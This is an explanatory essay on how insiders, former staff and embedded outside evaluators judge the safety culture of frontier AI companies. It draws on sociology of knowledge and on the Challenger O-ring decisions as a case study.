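# Insider and outsider knowledge in judging the safety culture of frontier AI companies

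## What safety culture is and who tries to judge it

Safety culture is the set of shared habits, priorities and assumptions that determine how an organisation treats danger in practice. In autumn 2026 it became a matter of public dispute at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. Several colleagues who stayed on publicly backed him. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with a pilot for four outside organisations. OpenAI's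 *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It was not obvious whether current and former staff or outside evaluators were better placed to see problems that a company had stopped noticing.

### A term from the nuclear industry

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 summary report on the Chernobyl accident (INSAG-1), but left its meaning open. Over the next five years the term spread through writing on nuclear safety, with little guidance on how to assess safety culture. INSAG's fourth report, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant,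 as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

That wording describes a good safety culture, but other writers use the term for whatever habits an organisation has, good or bad. RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, notes in *What is safety culture?* that no universal definition exists. The definitions it lists range from "the way we do things around here" to a shared system of meaning through which people understand hazards. The neutral sense is more useful for judging a company, since the point is to find out whether its habits are sound.

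A frontier developer could publish an exemplary safety policy and still have a poor safety culture. INSAG wanted every plant operator to have a written policy stating plainly that safety overrides production schedules if necessary. But it also held that good procedures are not enough if staff follow them mechanically, without thinking or feeling responsible for the result. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches and resigned in October 2026, made a similar complaint. As The News International summarizes it in *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought the company's problem was its culture rather than a missing rule.

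Safety climate is what staff say about safety priorities at a given moment, usually in answer to a questionnaire. It is easy to confuse with safety culture because many questionnaires claim to measure culture. Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist who advised power companies on safety, disputed that claim in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (2014). He argued that most such surveys cover a few selected elements of culture and mainly record how employees feel about their organisation. If nine in ten staff at an AI company say they feel free to raise concerns, that is useful to know, but it does not show what they no longer think of as a concern.

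### Schein's three levels

Schein instead divided culture into three levels. The surface level consists of visible practices, which he called artifacts, including how people behave and the climate a visitor can sense. The middle level consists of stated values, the reasons people give for what they do. The deepest level consists of unspoken assumptions, which members take for granted and which he argued drive daily behaviour.

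His own illustration is about teamwork rather than safety. Most American organisations say they value teamwork, but most of them pay and promote people individually. When someone asks why, the members eventually trace this to a belief that only individuals can be held accountable for what happens. At one such company, groups did exercises to reach consensus, but their decisions never stuck because the effective managers had an unstated practice of getting things done through private deals afterwards with everyone they depended on.

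Unspoken assumptions are the hardest level of culture for anyone to report because of how they form. Founders impose their values on a group, and if the group thrives, its members come to treat those values as simply the right way to think and behave. An employee who tries to describe the culture will then tend to recite the stated values, because the underlying assumptions do not feel like beliefs. A visitor can see the practices but does not know the history that would explain them. Schein thought that even an ethnographer, a researcher who studies a group by spending long periods among its members, would have to ask groups why they do certain things.

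He did think asking could work. *Nuclear Safety Culture*, from nuclearsafety.info, quotes his general advice to look for places where practice conflicts with stated values and then find out what drives the practice. A consultant he knew did this by asking groups of workers three questions: What are the important rules in this job? Is it ever all right to break them? Why is it all right in that case? Their answers to the third question revealed the assumption behind the practice. One New York crew had not worn their safety glasses in the manholes on a hot day because the lenses steamed up and they could not see their work.

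OpenAI offers an example at each level. A visible practice is the safety report that accompanies a major launch. A stated value appeared in the company's reply to Robinson's resignation, when OpenAI said it was making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The best candidate for an unspoken assumption comes from Robinson's resignation essay in The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", looking for problems and improving its guardrails in response. OpenAI openly calls this method "iterative deployment", but the premise that each failure will be small enough to learn from can go unsaid. Robinson disputes that premise in a fuller quotation in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), arguing that the approach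 guarantees periodic failures and that their scale grows as systems become more capable. The assumption fits Schein's picture of an early success coming to be taken for granted, but this is one man's reading, and colleagues who stayed might name a different assumption or deny holding this one.

Schein doubted that an organisation has a single set of assumptions about safety, and described at least three subcultures in every organisation. Executives think about finance and public reputation; one told him he wanted "the world's best and cost effective safety program" without noticing that cost was his real concern. Engineers would add more layers of defence if the budget allowed. Operators, who deal with the surprises, want enough people on the job. Research, product and security teams at an AI company probably differ in similar ways. If so, an observer who meets only one team learns little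 about the company as a whole.

### Blind spots

A blind spot is a danger or bad practice that an organisation's members either do not notice or no longer consider a problem. The definition deliberately covers both, but an observer has to look for each in a different way.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a danger that the developers of a machine-learning model missed. The model allocated care to high-risk patients in the United States, and it estimated how ill people were from how much their care had cost. Black patients spend far less on healthcare for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers had explicitly worried about bias but did not see the effect of their choice of measure. Interviewing them would probably not have revealed the problem, because they were unaware of it, and finding it took someone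 who knew how healthcare spending works.

Some dangers are known to an organisation's members but accepted, and these may be the more common kind in large accidents. Kroll and colleagues studied past disasters including Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and concluded that the hazards were well known beforehand and that social, political and economic pressures kept people from acting on them. One way this happens is what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a safety standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. An observer can often find such a danger by asking, because members can describe it even if they would not have thought to bring it up.

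IET's *Safety culture*, a briefing from a British engineering institution, says people may ignore a hazard because it reflects "custom and practice", or because raising it is unlikely to lead to action and may not be welcome. Only the first reason produces a blind spot in the sense above. An engineer who stays quiet because complaining is useless sees the danger and judges it correctly, but her knowledge does not make her employer any safer.

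### Who the observers are

Five kinds of observer try to judge a frontier developer's safety culture. They differ in what they can find out and in how much they risk by reporting it.

| Observer | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Daily work, internal messages and informal talk, though often only within one team | Low: pay, shares, friendships and career all depend on the company |
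| Former employee | Memories of the same things, which go out of date after departure | Higher, though shares, confidentiality duties and loyalties may remain |
| Ethnographer | Long periods of watching and asking, on terms the company grants | No stake in the product, but a continuing need for permission to stay |
| Embedded evaluator, a member of an outside body who works inside the company to assess it | Systems, documents and staff that an agreement covers | An outside employer, but the company controls the access and sometimes what the evaluator may publish |
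| Outsider with public documents | Published reports, disclosures of incidents, journalism | Highest: the company has little to withdraw |

In the table, the people who see the most also have the strongest reasons to see it the company's way. Embedded evaluation is an attempt to give evaluators similar access without those reasons. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic offers employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and says that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess. Whether a given programme counts as embedded evaluation depends on details such as whether evaluators can talk to employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations at OpenAI seemed free to do so.

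Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. That is a sensible aim, but an evaluator who knew exactly what the staff know would miss whatever the staff miss. To find those blind spots, evaluators have to bring some knowledge or standard that the company lacks, and keep it after months of working on the premises.

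### Four steps of detection

Before a company corrects a problem, someone has to see it, recognise it as a problem, report it, and be heard by a person with the power to act. A failure at any step hides the problem. It is hard for outsiders to tell which step failed, because a company where nobody noticed a danger and a company where managers ignored ten warnings about it can both look calm until something goes wrong.

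How much someone can see of a company's safety culture depends mostly on access. OpenAI employees can read the company's internal Slack without asking, but Von Arx told NPR that none of the embedded assessors can. The assessors therefore miss what employees say to one another when no evaluator is in the room.

Recognising a good safety culture requires something to compare it with. INSAG foresaw that people in the nuclear industry would read its account of a good safety culture and reply, "But this is what we do already". It therefore described the visible signs of such a culture in more detail and added questions that organisations could ask themselves. It also called it good practice for managers to supplement their internal checks with experts from other departments or outside the organisation, who bring a wider range of experience. A newcomer may find a practice strange that a ten-year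 veteran considers normal, but can also mistake a harmless shortcut for a serious failing.

An observer who has seen and understood the evidence may still be unable to report it fully. When METR reviewed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic had a redaction right, meaning it could remove material from METR's report before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that material had been redacted, but readers have to trust METR on much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

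Being heard is the step an observer controls least. Kroll and colleagues recount that some people at NASA and its contractors knew the shuttle's rubber seals could fail, but the launch went ahead. They list organisational cultures of "no bad news" among the preconditions of disaster that they find widespread in the technology industry. Once staff learn that their concerns lead nowhere, they also stop raising them.

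### Why culture is harder to audit than a test score

A model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks, describes one component of a system. Anyone with the model and the test can rerun it and compare results. Kroll and colleagues consider such scores necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety, because safety emerges from how people, incentives and machinery interact, and accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. They reject fears like Coxon's about disaster from future AI as a speculative distraction, but still conclude that judging safety requires examining the organisation.

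An auditor has no equivalent test for culture. INSAG's solution was to infer attitudes, which are intangible, from their visible results. Its suggested questions include whether staff follow procedures strictly when quicker methods are available, and whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens. These are good questions, but everyone at the plant knows the right answers. INSAG offered its full list as an aid to self-examination and warned against using it as a yes/no checklist. A company that knows its auditor's indicators can also work on those rather than on its culture. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that carry out risk management procedures as an end in themselves, regardless of whether they reduce risk.

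Quantitative measures help somewhat in judging safety culture. The IAEA report mentions unplanned shutdowns, radiation exposure and the time that safety systems spend out of service, and says that a plant's safety performance reflects its culture in the long term. Nuclear operators run similar machines for decades, which is long enough for such figures to become informative. Frontier AI developers replace their main product every few months, and there is no agreed way to inspect these companies yet. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations currently exist.

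Schein thought there was no ideal safety culture, and he called general criteria such as "there must be trust in the organization" relatively useless. He preferred to compare how particular groups handle particular dangers. At an AI company, that might mean asking who can delay a launch and what happened to the last person who tried to delay one.

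## Do members or strangers know a group better? Arguments from the sociology of knowledge

A long-serving employee at a frontier developer could probably say who can delay a launch and what happened to the last person who tried, but she might see nothing odd in how such cases are handled. A visitor might notice what she misses, but would first have to find out whom to ask. Sociologists of knowledge, who study how people's place in society affects what they can know, have debated this trade-off for more than a century. They wrote mostly about race, science and nuclear missiles, so their arguments need some adjusting for AI companies, and parts of them do not apply.

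### Merton's insiders and outsiders

The American sociologist Robert Merton took up the question when some scholars in the United States were calling for a "black social science" that only Black researchers could practise. Merton (1972), in *Insiders and Outsiders*, observed that during social conflict the members of a group tend to claim special access to knowledge about themselves, a claim he called the Insider doctrine. The strong version is that only members can understand the group, however long an outsider studies it. The weak version is that an outsider can reach the same understanding, but with more work and more mistakes.

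If the strong version were true, no assessor from METR could understand Anthropic's safety culture. Few people would say this outright, but those who complain that a critic has never trained a large model assume something close to it. The weak version is harder to dismiss. Merton wrote, in a passage quoted in Patricia Hill Collins's *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986), that it takes long immersion in a group to decipher "the unwritten grammar of conduct". Suppose a manager writes "Are we comfortable with this?" in a launch review. A colleague of five years may know that she wants the objections to stop, while a new evaluator would read it as a question.

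Merton described a matching doctrine for outsiders, based on their detachment. The strong form is that loyalty spoils members' judgement so badly that only non-members can see the group as it is. The weak form is that it is easier for non-members to see the group accurately.

Robert Merton rejected both the claim that only insiders can understand a group and the claim that only outsiders can, because both treat a person as a member of a single group. Everyone has a status set, meaning all the social positions they occupy at once, and so is an insider in some respects and an outsider in others. If only Black scholars can understand Black people, then by the same reasoning only Black women can understand Black women, and only young Black women can understand young Black women. Taken far enough, this reasoning implies that each person can understand only herself.

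People can be insiders to an AI company in some respects and outsiders in others. A security engineer at OpenAI is an insider to OpenAI, but may know little about how her colleagues choose training data. A METR evaluator is an outsider to Anthropic but belongs to the same small AI safety research community as many Anthropic researchers, and may find their outlook more familiar than Anthropic's own sales staff would. This shared background helps the evaluator understand the researchers more quickly, but also makes the evaluator slower to question beliefs they all hold.

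Merton's argument refutes the claims that only insiders or only outsiders can understand a group, but it doesn't settle who has the advantage on a particular problem. It also fits companies imperfectly, because a company can dismiss an employee for speaking out, whereas nobody can take away a person's race or sex for doing so.

Merton was more interested in what insiders and outsiders could learn from each other. An evaluator might ask why a failed test did not delay a launch, and an engineer might explain that the test is unreliable. The evaluator could then ask why the company still cites that test in its risk report, its written assessment of its models' dangers. Neither would be likely to think of that last question without the other.

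### Simmel's stranger

In a short essay of 1908, the German sociologist Georg Simmel described someone who is both a member and a stranger. Simmel's stranger arrives, stays and deals with everyone, as foreign merchants did in European towns, but he has no roots there and could still leave. Simmel thought that this mixture of nearness and distance gave the stranger a particular kind of objectivity. *The Sociological Significance of 'The Stranger'* outlines the essay and includes his example of Italian cities that invited judges from elsewhere because no native was free of prejudice. These judges usually served for a year or less, under rules meant to stop them from forming local ties, because the cities did not expect their freedom from prejudice to last by itself.

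Embedded evaluators resemble these judges, and Anthropic's condition that they own no equity in the company is a rule of the same kind. But the Italian cities mainly wanted someone neutral between local factions. A judge from Bologna had no stake in a quarrel between two Florentine families. An evaluator at an AI company has to judge the host itself, and Simmel's example does not show that strangers are neutral about their hosts.

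Simmel also noticed that people tell strangers things they hide from everyone close to them, presumably because the stranger has no part in their friendships and rivalries and can do little with the secret. But telling a secret to an evaluator who reports to the company's executives can have serious consequences. Employees might still confide in her, but only if they believe that she will protect their names and that their managers cannot work out who talked.

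The sociologist Alfred Schutz offered an explanation for why strangers notice what members do not. In a 1944 essay that Patricia Hill Collins draws on, he compared a group's ordinary thinking to a set of recipes. The recipes may be incomplete and contradict one another, but members trust them because they have always worked. A stranger has not lived through that history and so "has to place in question nearly everything that seems to be unquestionable" to the group. These recipes are close to what Schein called unspoken assumptions. A newcomer to OpenAI who did not see years of launches go well has less reason to trust that the next failure will be small.

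She also knows less about why the launches went well, and will question sound recipes along with bad ones. Members may then stop listening. Schutz thought that groups tend to doubt a stranger's loyalty, and Simmel remarked that the targets of an uprising have always blamed outside agitators. A company that wants to ignore an evaluator's finding can say that she does not understand how things work there, and sometimes this will be true.

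### Standpoint theory and the outsider within

Merton and Simmel had little to say about rank. Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers and sociologists developed from the 1970s onwards, is the view that people low in a hierarchy can often see things that those at the top miss.

The philosopher Sandra Harding applied standpoint theory to science in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991). Scientists usually pursue objectivity by checking one another's work, but she pointed out that this catches only biases that the checkers don't all share. If every member of a research community shares an assumption, they can repeat an experiment many times without exposing it. Harding proposed what she called "strong objectivity", in which researchers examine their own assumptions as critically as their data and start from questions that arise in the lives of people at the margins of their institutions.

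The same weakness affects safety reviews at an AI company. If two teams both assume that the company can learn from each failure in time, one can check the other's work thoroughly without questioning that assumption. Outside reviewers help only if they don't share it. Patricia Hill Collins notes that insiders hold similar views because they had similar training, and that their views may be even more alike when they also share a class, gender and race. An evaluator who has the same degree as the developers, and several of the same friends, is formally an outsider but probably shares many of their assumptions.

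Collins, an American sociologist, gave the theory its best-known concept, the "outsider within". She began with the Black women who worked as servants in white American households. As late as 1940, almost 60 percent of employed Black women were domestic workers. They cooked, cleaned, raised the children and learned the family's secrets, but they knew they would never belong to the family. Collins recounts an episode from the fieldwork of the sociologist Judith Rollins, who worked as a domestic for six months. While Rollins ate lunch in the kitchen, her employers talked as if she were not there. She took out a pad and wrote field notes for ten minutes, and they showed no sign of noticing.

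Collins argued that Black women who became sociologists were in a similar position. Students normally become insiders to a discipline by learning its way of thinking until they convert to it. White men gave up little by doing this, but Black women would have had to accept a picture of society that treated white men as the norm, so they had good reason to keep their distance. Collins thought this distance helped them notice that sociologists had left out some facts about Black women and distorted others, as in the theory that Black mothers ruled their families as matriarchs.

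Collins was writing about racial and sexual domination, so her argument applies only partly to a frontier developer, where most staff are well-paid professionals. Two of her mechanisms could still operate there: people talk freely in front of those they do not count as colleagues, and people harmed by an assumption have a reason not to adopt it. These mechanisms are most likely to apply to contract workers who rate a model's answers, support staff who read users' complaints, and engineers who are called at night when a safeguard fails. A contractor might know that she has ninety seconds to judge each answer, while the safety team sees only the finished scores. In Collins's terms, the time limit is an omission from what the safety team sees, and it would be a distortion for the company to describe the contractor's work as "expert review".

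The main standpoint theorists accept the common objection that a social position does not guarantee insight. Harding held that people achieve a standpoint through effort and do not get one automatically with their place in society. Collins wrote that the outlines of Black women's standpoint may not be clear to Black women themselves, so she gave Black women intellectuals the job of clarifying it. She also quotes the poet Audre Lorde's remark that people without power learn the manners of those who have it, "sometimes even adopting them for some illusion of protection". A contractor at an AI company who hopes for a permanent post likewise has strong reason to adopt the manners of those in charge.

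Low rank can also restrict what a person sees. Someone whose job is rating answers does not learn from it who can copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Standpoint theory is therefore more useful for deciding whom to interview than for deciding whom to believe. Evaluators also should not infer much from silence, since Collins warns that people in weak positions may hide their views to protect themselves.

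### Interactional expertise

An evaluator who talks to all these people still has to understand them, and many outside judges of AI companies have never trained a frontier model. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer some reassurance by distinguishing contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability only to talk about it fluently. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* compares interactional expertise to learning the language of a way of life one cannot fully take part in. It is more than a journalist's smattering of jargon, because the fluent speaker can answer new questions correctly, not just repeat old answers. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) argue in *Experiments with interactional expertise* that peer review, review committees and interdisciplinary projects all depend on it.

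Harry Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent more than thirty years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, but he did not do their physics. In the mid-2000s he entered an "imitation game", a version of the Turing test with a human in the machine's place. A gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine other specialists read both sets of answers without names and tried to identify Collins's. Seven could not tell, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

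The result is striking, but the test was small. The nine judges all read the same seven pairs of answers, so their verdicts were not nine independent trials, and Collins was the only sociologist involved. He later repeated the exercise on a larger scale, in *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016). A Cardiff physicist set eight technical questions, and Collins answered them along with gravitational-wave physicists, other kinds of physicists and other sociologists. Collins scored about as well as the specialists and markedly better than everyone else, including physicists from other fields. He also marked the answers, and his marks were much closer to the specialists' marks than the other groups' were.

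Long immersion seems to have made the difference in the 2006 experiments. Colour-blind people, who have heard others talk about colour all their lives, could pass as people with normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch have rarely spent time among those who have it, and they could not pass as having it.

The results suggest that AI evaluators who have never trained a frontier model could still learn to follow the developers' arguments and tell strong ones from weak ones. Harry Collins thought that managers of technical projects are in much the same position as he was. But he had decades to learn, and he warns that the skill fades without constant contact with the field. An embedded evaluator may have only months, in a field whose methods change within a year, so a brief stay followed by a long absence would probably not be enough.

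The test also measured a narrower skill than finding faults. Collins had to answer questions that a physicist had chosen, but an evaluator often has to come up with the questions, sometimes by reading a training log and noticing, as an experienced engineer would, that a number looks wrong. The imitation game doesn't show that someone who can talk fluently about a field can do this, so it would be sensible for an evaluation team to include at least one person who has done the work.

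By the time he marked the second test, Collins had learned to value the answers that specialists value, which is what interactional expertise requires. An evaluator who reached the same stage at an AI company would probably approve the arguments that its staff approve, including the bad ones. Schutz's stranger questions the recipes because she has not learned them, and an evaluator who learns them well enough to discuss them with experts may lose that advantage.

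### MacKenzie's certainty trough

Harry Collins's examples, the physicists and his own imitation of them, are about who understands a technology. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie asked who trusts it. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he argues that it is too simple to assume that the people closest to a technology have the most confidence in it and that ignorant people fear it. People who produce the knowledge about a technology often have serious doubts, because they know how the results came about. Doubt is lowest among people who are committed to the technology but only use the results, such as managers. It is high again among people who are alienated from the technology or committed to a rival. The trough is the dip in the middle of the curve when uncertainty is plotted against distance from the technology.

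The idea comes from his history of American nuclear missile guidance, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The United States could not test its missiles under wartime conditions. Test flights crossed the Pacific, whereas an attack on the Soviet Union would have crossed the Arctic, and specialists knew how much reasoning it took to predict accuracy on one route from tests on the other. People who used the accuracy figures to plan a war tended to doubt them less. Supporters of manned bombers, which competed with missiles, had much stronger doubts. Barry Goldwater, who championed the bombers, made the unreliability of missiles an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign.

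At an AI company, the researcher who runs a test for dangerous abilities is on the left of the curve. She may know that the score rose when she reworded the instructions, and that nobody has tried some other obvious wording. Her result then goes into a risk report as a single sentence, which an executive reads. He may be sincere when he tells a journalist that the model is safe to release. Critics outside the company are on the right. Their doubts are at least as strong as the researcher's but usually less specific. They are better placed than she is to ask whether such tests should be used to decide anything, though she can name the test that failed.

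One difficulty in applying MacKenzie's curve is that AI executives are not uniformly confident. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But an executive can fear the technology and still believe that his own company handles it well, and this belief is a common justification for building it. The curve is therefore more useful when people are asked about a particular safeguard than about AI in general.

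A reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), objects that moving right along the bottom axis means both moving away from the laboratory and changing political sides. Goldwater did not doubt missiles simply because he was far from the engineers. The distinction matters for AI critics, who include people with no technical contact and people who recently resigned from the companies. A former OpenAI researcher is close to the work and may also be alienated from the company, so her doubts could come from either source. An observer would have to ask what the doubts are about before deciding how much weight to give them.

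The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen raised a more damaging problem after observing and interviewing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them. She found it hard to separate producers of knowledge from users, because many groups in different places contribute to one climate model. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at identifying their own models' flaws. Frontier AI models are also the work of many teams. The researcher who doubts her own test may accept another team's security review without question, which puts her at the top of the curve for the test and in the trough for the review. Even her doubts about her own test may fade if she gets used to its faults, as in Vaughan's normalisation of deviance.

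Middle managers may also express less doubt than they feel. In the Tech Policy Press article *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success*, a labour researcher reports on interviews with 50 middle managers. A poor job market and executives' demands for optimism left them to keep up the illusion that the AI roll-out was succeeding. Their firms were adopting AI rather than developing it, but managers at a developer could be under similar pressure. Better reporting would help a manager who believes a safeguard works because nobody told her about its faults, but one who knows about the faults and hides them needs a safe way to disclose them.

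### Predictions about who misses what

Few people have tried these ideas on AI developers, but each leads to a prediction that an evaluator with good access could check.

| Idea | Prediction for an AI company | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Merton's status sets | Staff find more problems than technically trained outsiders in their own team's work, but not in other teams' work | Staff do better everywhere, or nowhere |
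| Simmel's and Schutz's stranger | New evaluators question more accepted practices in their first weeks than later | The number keeps rising the longer they stay |
| Patricia Hill Collins's outsider within | Contractors and junior staff describe steps that are missing from leaders' accounts, or that leaders describe wrongly | The accounts match, or the leaders' version proves more accurate |
| Harry Collins's interactional expertise | After long contact, evaluators who have never trained a model judge safety arguments about as well as those who have | A clear gap remains even after long contact |
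| MacKenzie's certainty trough | Managers who rely on a safeguard's test results trust it more than the people who ran the tests | Trust rises or falls steadily with distance from the tests |

The last prediction would be easy to test. An evaluator could choose one safeguard, ask people across the company how likely it is to fail within a year, and record how closely each person is involved in testing it. Their answers would show whether the trough exists there. Finding out who was right would take longer, because the estimates have to be compared with what happened, and a single safeguard that did not fail would be very little evidence either way.

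Schutz's account implies that an evaluator is most observant on arrival, which is when, by Harry Collins's account, she understands least. If both are right, the number of real problems she finds each month would rise while she learns the work and fall once she has come to see it as the staff do. Evaluators could look for that pattern by keeping a dated list, from the first day, of everything that strikes them as strange, and reviewing it after six months. For each item they no longer find strange, they would need to say whether they had learned a good reason for it or had just got used to it.

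## How NASA's engineers and managers came to accept known dangers

NASA, the American space agency, kept dated records of what its engineers found strange about the space shuttle. Its records of trouble with the booster rockets begin in 1977, nine years before a booster failed and destroyed the shuttle Challenger, killing all seven people on board. The records show how skilled people got used to a danger they had written down themselves. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after its staff had got used to a different danger in much the same way.

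### The evidence on the O-rings

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, one as a backup to the other. The designers expected that hot gas would never touch the rings and that the pressure of ignition would tighten the joint.

In a 1977 test the joint opened instead. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), Thiokol's engineers doubted that the opening would cause serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, thought it "unacceptable" to leave the design alone, and he drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign. One warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either memo.

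Hot gas first damaged a ring in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission. Before each launch, NASA held a series of flight readiness reviews, starting with the contractor, then at Marshall, and finally at headquarters in Washington. Nobody raised the damage at the headquarters review for the next flight. A year later, Marshall's managers accepted Ray's point that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could kill the crew, and headquarters signed a waiver so the shuttle could keep flying with it. Several managers still believed the backup would almost always work.

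After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, so Marshall concluded in its problem report that the damage was no reason to hold up a launch. The designers had expected no damage at all, but Marshall now accepted damage up to a certain depth, with a margin of about five percent.

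One of NASA's safety checks made the damage more frequent. Technicians tested each joint for leaks by pumping in air, and at higher pressures the air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings. Hot gas later came through those holes. As NASA raised the test pressure on the joints at the nozzle from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 to 88 percent. Witnesses from both organisations told the Rogers Commission they had known about the connection. They kept the higher pressure because it gave a more reliable leak test.

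In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its rings at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C), the coldest launch until then, and gas got past the main ring in two of the joints between segments. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made such leaks more likely and that the condition, though "not desirable", was "acceptable". That April a main ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had solved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived it for every later launch, including Challenger's.

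### Normalisation of deviance and structural secrecy

The sociologist Diane Vaughan built her idea of the normalisation of deviance on this history. The people involved followed their procedures. They ran tests, calculated margins and filed waivers, basing each decision on the previous one. Someone who joined the programme in 1984 would have found a known problem that had already been quantified and a record of safe flights.

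The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, thought the reasoning was bad engineering. Officials had noted that erosion reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* compares this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has not collapsed, but it has no safety factor, because engineers did not design the beam to crack. He also compared the argument from past flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little reason to expect to survive the next.

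Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for how division of work, hierarchy and paperwork keep information from the people who need it, even when nobody intends it. After the cold launch of January 1985, the analysis for Marshall's review ran to 18 pages and included low temperature as a factor. By the time it reached headquarters, it was a one-page chart that listed the risk as acceptable and left out temperature. The chart also cited the backup ring as a reason for confidence, more than two years after Marshall had formally stopped counting on it.

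In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to clear problems that had been open for more than six months, and Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Rogers Commission asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's problem-tracking system listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger flew. Mulloy later called the entry an error.

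### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, the forecast temperature for the next morning's launch was 26°F (−3°C). Engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah were alarmed because cold stiffens rubber, and the rubber rings might not move fast enough to fill the gap as the joint opened. In a telephone conference with Marshall that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the rings were at least as warm as on the coldest earlier flight.

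According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that no one was listening. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided, and Thiokol rejoined the call to recommend launching. Nobody spoke when a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed.

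Lund told the inquiry that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he said, Thiokol's staff found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they could not. He did not notice the reversal until days later.

The engineers were right, but their case had a weakness. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, and someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75 degrees. The discussion covered only flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern by temperature. Including the undamaged flights shows that damage was more common in the cold. All four flights at 63 degrees or below had damage, compared with only three incidents in twenty flights at 66 or above. Four cold flights are not many, but this comparison was far better evidence than anyone presented, and neither NASA nor Thiokol had ever put the figures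 together.

Mulloy telephoned the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, at about 11:30 that night. They discussed the weather facing the ships that would recover the boosters. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings because he thought the issue was settled and was for his own level of management to decide.

### What hindsight adds

Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's 1996 book of the same name, describes her work as a ten-year historical ethnography. She read NASA's documents and the interviews recorded for the inquiry, and conducted more interviews herself, but never watched the engineers and managers at work. She could compare documents from every level of the organisation, which nobody inside it had done at the time.

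It also meant relying on people who were explaining their own conduct after seven deaths. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that everyone had known about the O-ring problem and that the review records would show it, but the investigators found nothing about it in the reviews for Challenger's flight. Hindsight also makes Ray's memos stand out from thousands of others. The headquarters official who signed the 1983 waiver remembered the boosters as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had". The people who worked on the shuttle's main engines worried about the engines instead. Feynman (1988) recalled in *An Outsider's Inside View of the Challenger Inquiry* that when Challenger exploded, they were sure an engine had caused it.

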